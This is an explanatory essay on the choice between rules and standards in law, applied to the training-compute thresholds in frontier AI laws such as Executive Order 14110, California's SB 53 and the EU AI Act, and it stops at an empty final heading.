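# Rules, Standards and Numeric Thresholds in AI Legislation

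## Rules, standards and training compute

Rules and standards are the two basic forms of legal command. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. They differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts (*ex ante*), so applying it is mostly a matter of finding facts, such as using a radar gun to check whether the car was doing 60. Whoever applies a standard decides what it requires in a given case, usually after the event (*ex post*). To decide whether 50 was too fast on a wet road at dusk, a judge must first work out what "reasonable" meant on that road.

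Legislators face the same choice between rules and standards when they write laws for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws have to separate a small group of models from all other software. Since 2023, most drafters have done this with a rule that sets a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The obligations that these laws place on developers are mostly far less exact.

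In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two forms by when their content is set, as part of an economic analysis of what each costs to write and apply. He separates this timing from complexity, which is easily confused with it. A speed limit with separate figures for lorries, school zones and fog is more complicated than a single figure, but it is still a rule because a driver can look up all of it beforehand.

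In practice, a law can be partly a rule and partly a standard. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, placed rules and standards at the ends of a spectrum and described how a law can move along it. A speed limit remains a rule, though a less pure one, if courts occasionally excuse a driver who was taking a sick friend to hospital, but it becomes something close to a standard if they excuse drivers often and unpredictably. Precedent can move a standard towards a rule. For example, a law might require only that landlords provide "habitable" flats. Once courts treat an earlier decision as establishing that a flat without heating is never habitable, the standard contains a rule. Lists of factors that a judge must weigh fall somewhere in between, since they specify which facts matter but not how much.

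A single statute can also use a rule to decide which models or developers it covers and a standard for some of the duties it imposes on them. The coverage test in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, is a rule, set at 10^26 operations. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This duty is closer to a standard, because much of what a good framework contains remains open. Other duties in the law are rules, such as the 15-day deadline for those developers to report a critical safety incident.

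Four terms help in judging how well a coverage test works. A law is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, as when it requires every manufacturer to fit a safety device, even one whose design makes the device redundant. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant to cover. For example, a night-time ban on noise above 100 decibels lets a neighbour play a stereo at 99 beside an open window. Korobkin, who gives both examples, adds that the noise limit may make matters worse, because people who want to be loud will move to just below it. Administrability is how easily and reliably officials and regulated parties can apply a law; a police officer needs only a second or two to apply a speed limit. Legal certainty is people's ability to know in advance what the law requires of them, as drivers can when a speed limit is a fixed number.

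Rules tend to be easy to administer and to provide legal certainty, but they also tend to be over- and under-inclusive. Standards can also produce poor results, because a judge may draw the line in the wrong place, and a nervous driver who cannot tell what speed is reasonable may drive needlessly slowly, at 30.

### Counting the operations

A developer trains a language model by running text through it, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to improve later predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is a coverage test based on whether training compute exceeds a stated number. The US measures count "integer or floating-point operations", so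 the total stays the same if developers switch to whole-number arithmetic.

FLOP is easy to mistake for FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. A law review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is then like a set reading on the odometer. Slow chips can reach the same threshold as fast ones, but they take longer.

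Developers and regulators have no agreed method for deciding which operations count toward training compute. Most published estimates cover the final pre-training run, the long stage in which the model learns from a large and varied body of data, but leave out earlier trial runs and later fine-tuning. Legal definitions often include more. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inference, the computation a model performs when people use it, is separate, although for a popular system it can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

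For pre-training, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula includes only the parameters in use.

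Meta published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A model of this size crosses 10^25 after about 4 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 41 trillion. Official counting methods matter most for models near a threshold. An error of 10 per cent would leave Llama 3.1 405B on the same side of both thresholds, but it could decide whether the law applies to a model at 9.8 × 10^25.

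### Compute for capability, capability for risk

Legislators use training compute as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk of severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

Part of the appeal of a training compute threshold is that developers know the figure early. Frontier training runs need tens of thousands of chips, and companies plan them closely. Heim (2024) pointed out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that a developer can calculate the total from the planned design and the amount of data before training starts. A law can then attach duties to the training itself, such as strong security against theft of the model. If coverage depends on what a model can do, regulators and developers generally have to wait until there is a model to examine.

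The other attraction is that capability has tended to rise with compute. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, equations that relate training compute to loss, a measure of the error in a model's predictions. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, along with parameters and data in suitable proportion. Legislators worry about the ability to carry out real tasks, which also rises with compute, but much less evenly.

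A training compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, whereas a speed limit uses only one proxy, speed for danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. One reason it gives is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

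Training compute can be a poor measure of capability for several reasons, of which better algorithms are probably the most important. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. A fixed threshold would then miss more and more models as capable as those it once covered. Fine-tuning and access to tools can also add a good deal of capability with little compute. Conversely, a model trained on too little data for its size can use a great deal of compute and still be mediocre.

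Capability may also jump as training compute grows. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then rose well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and argue that a test giving partial credit would show steady improvement. They may well be right about the statistics, but that offers legislators little reassurance, because a nearly correct weapon recipe is much less dangerous than a correct one.

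The link between capability and risk is even weaker. Two equally capable models pose different risks if one has a thousand users and the other a hundred million, so the EU's AI Act includes the number of users among its criteria for designating a model. A specialised model can also be dangerous even if it is useless for most purposes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with its general threshold of 10^26. When Heim wrote in April 2024, one model appeared to have crossed the biological threshold, and no publicly known model had reached the general one.

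Heim would address these weaknesses by using the number to trigger closer scrutiny and basing the developer's obligations on other grounds. This works well against over-inclusion. Korobkin observed that an over-broad rule does little damage when compliance is easy. For example, a ban on leaving any litter in a park also covers apple cores, but carrying one home is no great burden. Similarly, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces little burden if the law requires only a notice and some test results. Heim's approach helps much less with under-inclusion, because a model that stays below the threshold never triggers the scrutiny.

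### The numbers in use

The European Union set its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations and the American states set theirs at 10^26, so the European threshold covers many more models. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 by June 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number above the higher threshold at a handful in mid-2026, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The thresholds also have different legal effects. Crossing the European one creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws automatically unless the developer shows otherwise, whereas a model above the American one meets the statutory definition.

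Illinois modelled its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on the California and New York acts, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act largely follows the state definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act also uses 10^26 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A bill that Anthropic drafted uses the European threshold instead, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks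 Warns*, 2026). By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Measure | Date | Number of operations | Status in December 2026 | Source |
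|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*; Heim |
| SB 1047 (California) | Introduced February 2024 | 10^26, plus training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 | *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* |
| AI Act (EU) | Adopted June 2024 | 10^25, as a presumption | Law | Rijo |
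| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 | Law | Rijo |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Law | Rijo |
| Great American AI Act (US) | June 2026 | 10^26 | Draft | Future of Privacy Forum |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | 10^26 | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Greenberg Traurig |
| FRONTIER Act, original version (US) | July 2026 | 10^26 | Introduced; revised version followed | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
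| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | October 2026 | 10^25 | Draft | 24/7 Wall St. |

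## The costs of deciding in advance and deciding afterwards

Somebody has to work out what a law requires in a given situation, whether the law is a rule or a standard. Kaplow treats this work as an economic cost and asks when each form costs less.

Rules usually cost more to write than standards, but they cost less to follow and enforce. To set a sensible speed limit, legislators need accident figures, some knowledge of road surfaces and a view on how much drivers' time is worth. They need very little of this to require a "reasonable" speed. Once there is a limit, however, a driver only has to read the sign and an official only has to measure the speed, whereas a standard requires both to judge the road, the weather and the traffic.

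Legislators do the work of writing a rule once, and the rule saves work each time someone uses it, so rules become more worthwhile as the same question recurs. A traffic study would be wasted on a country with one road and one driver, but it makes sense in a country with millions of drivers, where the alternative is a fresh inquiry into every journey. Road accidents are also common, but they differ so much from one another that courts still judge most of them by a general standard of reasonable care.

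A count of how often a rule is used should also include people who follow it without ever dealing with a court or an official. For every driver who contests a speeding fine, many others see the sign and slow down, and the rule's clarity saves them effort too.

### A formula and an example

A short formula, simpler than Kaplow's own analysis, captures the comparison:

total cost = F + n(c + e)

F is the fixed cost of writing the law. The letter n stands for the number of determinations, meaning the occasions on which a citizen or an official has to work out how the law applies. Each determination costs c in time and fees. It also carries an expected loss e from misclassification, which is the chance that the law treats the case wrongly multiplied by the harm that results. With R for the rule and S for the standard, the rule is cheaper overall when:

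n[(cS + eS) − (cR + eR)] > FR − FS

The left side is the rule's saving over all n determinations, and the right side is the extra cost of writing it.

In an invented example, a rule costs 100 to write and a standard costs 20. Each determination costs 1 under the rule and 5 under the standard. The rule is cruder, so its expected loss from misclassification is 2 per determination, against 1 for the standard. The total cost per determination is therefore 3 under the rule and 6 under the standard, so the rule makes up its extra drafting cost of 80 after about 27 determinations.

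Now suppose that technology changes and the rule's line starts to fall in the wrong place, raising its expected loss from 2 to 6. Each determination now costs 7 under the rule and 6 under the standard, so the rule's total cost stays higher however many determinations are made.

| Determinations | Total cost of the standard | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the rule if its expected loss is 6 |
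|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 130 | 170 |
| 27 | 182 | 181 | 289 |
| 100 | 620 | 400 | 800 |

Frequent use favoured the rule before the change, but now counts against it because the same error recurs in every case. The rule's advantage also shrinks well before it disappears. Raising the expected loss from 4 to 4.5 doubles the number of determinations the rule needs to break even, from 80 to 160.

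Cheaper legal advice would have a similar effect. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers are improving legal search and prediction, which reduces the uncertainty that counts against standards. In the example, if the cost of a determination under the standard fell from 5 to 2, the two laws would cost the same per case, and the rule would never recover its extra cost of 80.

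The formula is too simple because it assigns the same cost to every determination under a standard, whereas precedent makes later ones cheaper. Once a court has ruled on flats without heating, later landlords can look up the ruling instead of litigating the question again.

### When people bother to learn the law

The example so far assumes that people find out what the law requires. Kaplow's analysis also covers people who may decide that finding out is too expensive. When learning a rule costs less than predicting how a court will apply a standard, people are more likely to follow the rule.

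*Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) explains why a legislature might expect people to take legal advice under a rule but not under a standard. A lawyer can find the content of a rule in the statute, but has to study past decisions to predict how a court will apply a standard.

For example, the owner of a small factory may want to pour a solvent into a drain. Knowing the law is worth 3 to the owner, because a wrong guess could lead to a fine or to paying for disposal that the law does not require. If advice costs 1 under a rule and 5 under a standard, the owner will buy it under the rule and guess under the standard. A judge may later apply the standard perfectly, but by then the solvent is in the river. A fairly crude rule can therefore lead to better behaviour than a standard with better content.

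Rules lose this advantage when people would not look up the law in either form. Most pedestrians have never read the statute on crossing the road, so its clarity does little for them. If officials seldom enforce such a law, a standard may be cheaper, because few people will pay to work out what it means. A large company with its own legal department, by contrast, will probably study the law whichever form it takes. A rule will save it some fees but may not change its conduct much.

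Some standards are also easy to learn. Korobkin describes a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law permits disposal "where reasonable", the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives. If the law requires only what is commercially reasonable, the manufacturer can look at what other firms in its industry do, which may well take less effort than reading a complicated rule. Kaplow's result depends on standards being harder to predict than rules, but a standard tied to common practice can be easier to predict.

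### Timing and complexity

The usual complaint about rules is that they are crude. Kaplow attributes this crudeness to simplicity, and how simple to make a law is a separate choice from whether to decide its content in advance or afterwards. His encyclopedia chapter, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), therefore covers the precision of the law and the choice between rules and standards in separate parts.

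A court judging whether a speed was reasonable might consider the road, the weather, the traffic and the condition of the tyres. Legislators could put the same factors into a long schedule, with a speed limit for every combination. If they weighed the factors as the court does, the two laws would classify every driver identically and differ only in who weighed the factors and when. A court can also apply a standard crudely. If judges treated every speed above 60 as unreasonable without considering anything else, the standard would be as over-inclusive as a simple speed limit.

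Comparisons between rules and standards often pair a simple rule with a standard that a court applies with great care. The standard then looks more accurate only because the court considers more facts. Legislators who want fewer errors can keep the rule and add detail to it, though a more detailed rule takes more work to write and apply.

To extend the invented numbers, suppose a more detailed rule costs 160 to write instead of 100, and each determination costs 2 instead of 1 because the rule takes more effort to use. Its expected loss from misclassification falls from 2 to 0.5. Including that loss, each determination costs 2.5, compared with 3 under the simple rule, so the detailed rule recovers the extra 60 only after 120 determinations. The standard is cheapest for questions that come up fewer than about 27 times, the simple rule for those that come up between about 27 and 120 times, and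 the detailed rule for those that come up more often.

In a 1983 article on how administrative agencies should write rules, the law professor Colin Diver identified three qualities of a precise rule. It is transparent if its words have clear and widely shared meanings. It is accessible if people can apply it to an actual situation without much effort. It is congruent if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wants.

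Diver's example was a US aviation rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Everyone could understand the rule and apply it with a birth certificate, but it grounded healthy pilots of 61 and let some unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. An alternative rule would bar anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This seems to match the purpose exactly, but doctors might all disagree about what it means. The agency could also publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure and other measurements. The tables might identify dangerous pilots well, and every entry would be clear, but they would be laborious to use.

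In the formula, transparency and accessibility both lower c, the cost of a determination, while congruence lowers e. Diver's distinction therefore refines Kaplow's account of what a determination costs. For example, a table of measurements can be expensive to use even when everyone agrees on what each entry means, and clearer wording would not reduce that cost.

Kaplow's separation of timing from complexity has a limit, however, since legislators can write down only the distinctions they have thought of. Korobkin argues that even complex rules will miss some relevant variations because lawmakers specify them in advance. This seems right for any field in which important facts do not yet exist when legislators write the law. They can fix a rule that ignores wet roads by adding detail, but they could hardly have included a kind of vehicle that nobody had invented.

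### Laws that go out of date

Economists had considered the cost of keeping laws up to date well before Kaplow wrote. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) treated specificity as a matter of degree. Under their approach, a legislature should add detail as long as the benefits, such as better guidance and fewer trials, exceed the costs, which include replacing specific provisions as conditions change.

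The costs of deciding in advance also include bargaining among legislators. A hundred legislators may agree quickly that factories must take reasonable care, then spend a year disputing the permitted level of each pollutant. The fixed cost in Kaplow's comparison therefore depends on politics as well as research. A legislature may choose a standard even for a question that recurs every day, because its members cannot agree on a rule. It may instead choose a rule if its members find it easier to compromise on a number than on a principle.

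Fon and Parisi (2007) give obsolescence a larger role in *On the optimal specificity of legal rules*, which examines how the best level of detail in a law depends on the pace of change and the volume of litigation. More litigation favours specific laws, for much the same reason that recurrence favours rules in Kaplow's analysis. Because detailed provisions become outdated sooner, faster change favours general laws.

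A rule recovers the higher cost of writing it only if it is used enough times before it becomes obsolete. The rule in the original example needed about 27 determinations. If people make 10 determinations a year, a rule that stays useful for five years will cover 50 and is worth writing. A rule that legislators must replace after two years will cover only 20, so the standard would have been cheaper, even if the rule caused no additional errors during those two years.

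Whether regular revision is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to update the rule. Over two years and 20 determinations, the rule saves 60 compared with the standard. Regular revision is well worth it if an agency can update the number for 15, but not if every update requires a new statute at the original cost of 100.

The right answer to an identical case can change from one year to the next, which Korobkin calls "chronological heterogeneity". His example is a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap the next. A rule that lets manufacturers leave it out is right in the first year but wrong in the second. A standard that requires any precaution worth its cost gives the right answer in both years, if courts keep up with prices.

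Legislators can also share the work with judges. Fon and Parisi trace the modern debate to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1776 proposed a two-tier system. The legislature would deliberately leave the law incomplete. The public would learn general standards, and judges would turn them into rules for individual cases. One advantage in a changing field is that judges could change the detailed rules, which go out of date fastest, without a new statute.

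*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* adds the date of enactment to the choice of how precise a law should be. In finance, an option is a right to make a decision later, and it is worth more when the future is uncertain. An imprecise law has some of the same value because it leaves part of the decision open. In fields with rapid innovation, legislators also learn more by delaying enactment, and the less precise the law they plan, the less they need to wait. They may therefore be choosing between a general law now and a specific one in a few years, but the activity continues without the law while they wait.

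### When only the firms know the costs

In Kaplow's model, regulators can learn what they need to know by paying for research. Some information can't be bought this way, because a bank or a factory may know what a new requirement would cost it and have good reason to hide this from the regulator. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models regulation under these conditions.

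The main example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the whole financial system safer, but a bank that raises it bears the cost and receives little of the benefit. Raising capital is much cheaper for some banks than for others. The regulator would like only the low-cost banks to hold more, but it has to set the same requirement for all of them.

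With a rule, the regulator estimates the share of low-cost banks and announces a requirement. With a standard, it tells banks only to take due care. Each bank chooses how much capital to hold, and the regulator observes these choices before it decides what due care means. Banks that hold too little then have to add capital, and banks that hold more than they need may reduce it. Either adjustment has a cost.

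In one numerical example, high capital at one bank benefits society by 0.5. High capital costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and changing course later costs 0.05. Nobody knows what share of the banks have low costs, and every share from none to all is equally likely. A high requirement would be worthwhile only if the expected share were at least 56 per cent, but it is 50 per cent. The best available rule is therefore a low requirement, which leaves every bank as it was and gains nothing.

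The standard does better. Low-cost banks raise their capital at the outset and high-cost banks do not, so the regulator can see how many of each there are. If more than 55 per cent have raised it, the regulator requires the rest to do the same. Otherwise it sets a low requirement, and the low-cost banks cut back. After adjustment costs, society gains 0.076 per bank on average. When Kotowski and colleagues kept the expected share of low-cost banks at 50 per cent but made extreme shares less likely, the gain fell to 0.046, because the regulator knew more at the start and had less to learn by waiting.

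Under a standard, regulators can learn from firms' behaviour, an advantage that Kaplow's comparison leaves out. In the formula, this learning reduces the standard's expected loss from misclassification, but adjustment adds a cost. Regulators can't learn this way if adjustment is too expensive. In the version with many banks, once adjustment costs more than low-cost banks pay for high capital, all the banks make the same initial choice, so the regulator learns nothing and a rule does at least as well as the standard.

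Firm size also matters. When there are many small banks, no single bank can affect the final requirement, so each makes its best guess. A lone bank knows that the regulator will respond to its choice. In the model, it never reveals its costs through its initial choice, because a low-cost bank would imitate a high-cost one to get a lenient requirement. If adjustment is very expensive, the bank can hold little capital and rely on the regulator not to order a change, since the order would do more harm than good. In that case, the regulator would have done better to announce a high requirement in advance.

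In the model, rules are not always the best choice for large firms. At intermediate adjustment costs, a lone bank may start with high capital because it fears an expensive order to raise it later. The regulator can then set a low requirement. A low-cost bank will keep its capital high, because cutting back would cost more than it saved, and a high-cost bank will pay to cut back. Each type ends up with the level of capital that suits it, which no uniform rule could achieve.

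Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement and a regulator that knows the value of the safety benefit, though they acknowledge that real regulators would struggle to measure it. They also leave out the costs of gathering public information, which are central to Kaplow's analysis, so their results are best read as an addition to his comparison. They also suggest that regulators may do well to combine rules and standards. A rule could exclude the lowest level of care at the start, and a standard could settle the choice among the remaining levels after firms had acted.

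### Biased drivers and biased judges

Kaplow's model and the bank example both assume that people weigh costs and probabilities sensibly. Korobkin asked how the systematic errors that psychologists have found would affect the comparison between rules and standards.

One such error is self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts in one's own favour. In experiments that Korobkin describes, people read the facts behind a lawsuit, played one of the parties, and thought the facts favoured the side they played. A standard leaves more room for this bias than a rule. Most drivers can persuade themselves that their usual speed is reasonable, but it is harder for a driver going 70 to believe they are within a limit of 55.

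Self-serving bias pushes people to be less careful under a vague law, whereas economists had expected nervous people to be too careful. A standard may therefore discourage useful activity less than expected and permit more harm. The bias also leads to more trials. Parties usually settle unless the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to pay. Because self-serving bias tends to make each side overrate its own case, most disagreements make a trial more likely, whereas disagreements caused by random errors would be as likely to help a settlement as to prevent one.

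Judges have a different problem, hindsight bias. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A judge who decides whether a factory took reasonable care usually does so after an explosion, when the danger seems obvious. The factory may lose even if its precautions were sensible at the time, which makes the standard over-inclusive in practice even if its wording is not too broad. Hindsight matters less under a rule, because the judge only has to find out whether the factory fitted the required valve. It also matters less under standards that refer to industry practice, since what other firms were doing does not depend on whether this factory had an explosion.

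These two biases mostly strengthen the case for rules by raising the errors and costs of standards. Korobkin's other findings are more mixed. People tend to follow community norms, and they can learn the norm from a clear number. A limit of 100 decibels may lead considerate neighbours to turn down their music even when they expect no fine. But considerate people may also now play their music at 99 decibels because they wrongly assume that anything under the limit is acceptable. Korobkin thinks that neither psychology nor economics settles the choice between rules and standards.

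### Staying just under the line

The bank model leaves out the way the neighbour at 99 decibels responds to the rule. Once lawmakers have fixed a rule, nobody can influence its content by acting strategically, but people can still change which side of the line they are on. If enough of them do so, cases pile up just below the threshold, which economists call bunching.

Bunching occurs because crossing a threshold triggers the full cost at once. Suppose a set of duties begins at 50 employees and costs a firm €40,000 a year. A firm with 49 employees will not hire another if that person would add only €10,000 to its annual profit before that cost. A firm with good reasons to grow to 200 will cross the threshold and pay. The data should therefore show more firms just below 50 employees, and fewer just above, than the smooth pattern expected without the threshold.

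France provided a well-known test, since many of its labour laws applied from 50 employees. Firms of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, for example, and follow a more demanding procedure for collective redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular way, which gives roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French figures departed from this pattern, with a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and fewer large firms than the line for small firms would predict.

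The three economists used the size of these departures to estimate that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. The estimates of total loss depend on their model of the whole economy, so they are less certain than the bulge, which is visible in the raw counts.

Some of the bulge may come from how firms count their staff. In 2010, the French economists Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier reported that the break at 50 was much weaker in payroll records than in firms' tax filings. Some companies had probably passed 50 employees but reported fewer. A threshold can therefore distort what people report as well as what they do, and reports are easier to adjust when the counting method is open to argument, as it is for training compute.

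Bunching changes Kaplow's comparison because the rule's expected loss from misclassification now depends both on where lawmakers draw the line and on what happens to those who cross it. If the fiftieth employee had triggered only a short form, few French firms would have had a reason to stop at 49. Heavier duties at the same number give more firms a reason to stay below it, and firms already close to it are the most likely to do so.

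## Executive Order 14110: a number standing in for a broad definition

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on the most powerful AI models they were developing. The order called these "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is an old term in security policy for technology that people can use for good or harm, such as nuclear technology, which can produce power or bombs. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen et al., 2026) points out that the order used the term narrowly. The order's definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, while the order mentions discrimination and damage to privacy elsewhere.

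*Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains two tests for these models. One describes a dangerous model in words, and the other is a pair of numbers meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria.

| | Broad definition | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad | Any, with a lower number for mainly biological sequence data |
| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data |
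| Range of uses | Wide | Irrelevant |
| Danger | High performance, at once or after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Irrelevant |
| When a developer can apply it | Mostly after training and testing | Before training |

The broad definition was a standard. It included examples of serious risk, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, but someone had to judge what "substantially" meant for a particular model. A model might help a chemistry student more than a textbook does and still make mistakes that ruin the result. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the definition covered it. Even the parameter count was loose, since "tens of billions" has no exact lower end. The order disregarded safeguards, so a developer could not escape the definition by training a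 model to refuse dangerous requests.

The placeholder is a rule, and it alone determined who had to report. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, which would apply to any model above the numeric thresholds until the department defined its own "technical conditions". The duty would have missed a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that helped novices make a nerve agent, while covering a harmless one trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

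Companies above the threshold had to describe their current and planned training, their security measures, and who held the model's weights (its stored parameters). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. If the broad definition had determined which companies were covered, a company would often have had to run these tests to find out whether it had to report the results. For training it was only planning, it would have had no model to test. In Diver's terms, the number was easier to apply than the broad definition but less congruent with the order's purpose.

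### Commerce's instructions and its proposal

The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly "as needed". This resembles Bentham's two-tier system, with an agency in place of the judges.

The department began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal repeated the broad definition almost word for word, but the number again triggered the duty to report. Anyone in the United States who conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have to notify the bureau each quarter. The bureau would then send questions and allow 30 days for answers. A company that no longer had any such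 activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

After more than ten months, the bureau had not changed the number. It made larger changes to the definition of a big computing cluster, whose owners also had to report. The order had counted only machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. The bureau dropped the single-data-centre requirement and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the order's minimum capacity of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would take at least 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order's use of both a total and a speed made the two easy to confuse, and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly describes 10^26, the total, as a number of calculations per second.

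The proposal also partly settled how to count operations. A multiplication and the addition that follows it would count as two operations, as in the usual formula. A developer who counted the pair as one would report half as many, enough to bring a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations under the 10^26 threshold. Training would include fine-tuning, but the text did not make clear whether a developer should add a pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 operations to a later fine-tuning run of 2 × 10^25, which together would exceed the threshold.

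The order also gave Commerce no criterion for changing the threshold and did not say whether to raise or lower it. The bureau suggested that updates might limit how many more companies the duty covered as the industry grew, which implies raising the threshold. Heim considered having regulators lower a threshold as algorithms improve, so that it keeps tracking the same level of capability. He doubted that they should do this automatically, because society may also get better at coping with a given capability, in which case the threshold could stay the same or rise. The order's phrase "as needed" would have allowed any of these approaches, although administrative law limits how freely agencies can revise a definition.

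### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for the number, and none of its drafters appears to have explained it publicly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that some scholars and AI companies also supported a compute threshold. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) relays a Politico report on RAND's part in the order as a whole, but this does not show that anyone at RAND chose the number.

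The closest thing to a statement from the drafters is an ABC News report that people who had written such regulations acknowledged the numbers were an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from the next generation. The article does not name these people, and it covers California's bill as well as the order, but the account is at least consistent with how high the order's threshold was. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, and almost a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security still thought that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

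Heim inferred from the number that the drafters judged no existing model dangerous enough to worry about, even allowing for later improvements. By his account, fine-tuning and similar techniques can add as much capability as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, so a cautious drafter would want to know what existing models could do with them. He also observed that each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last. A threshold slightly above existing models would therefore catch the next generation, and a developer could hardly avoid it by training with slightly less compute.

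On this reading, 10^26 was just the next power of ten, and the drafters probably never tried to measure where danger begins. That would explain why critics found little evidence for it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the number has no strong technical basis, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by ABC News, saw no clear scientific support for using such measures as a proxy for risk. Neither objection shows that another number would have been better. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told ABC News that the operation count was generally agreed to be about the best measure available.

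New models soon exceed a threshold chosen this way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. By its estimates, the first model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, less than 16 months after Biden signed the order.

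### The lower line for biological data

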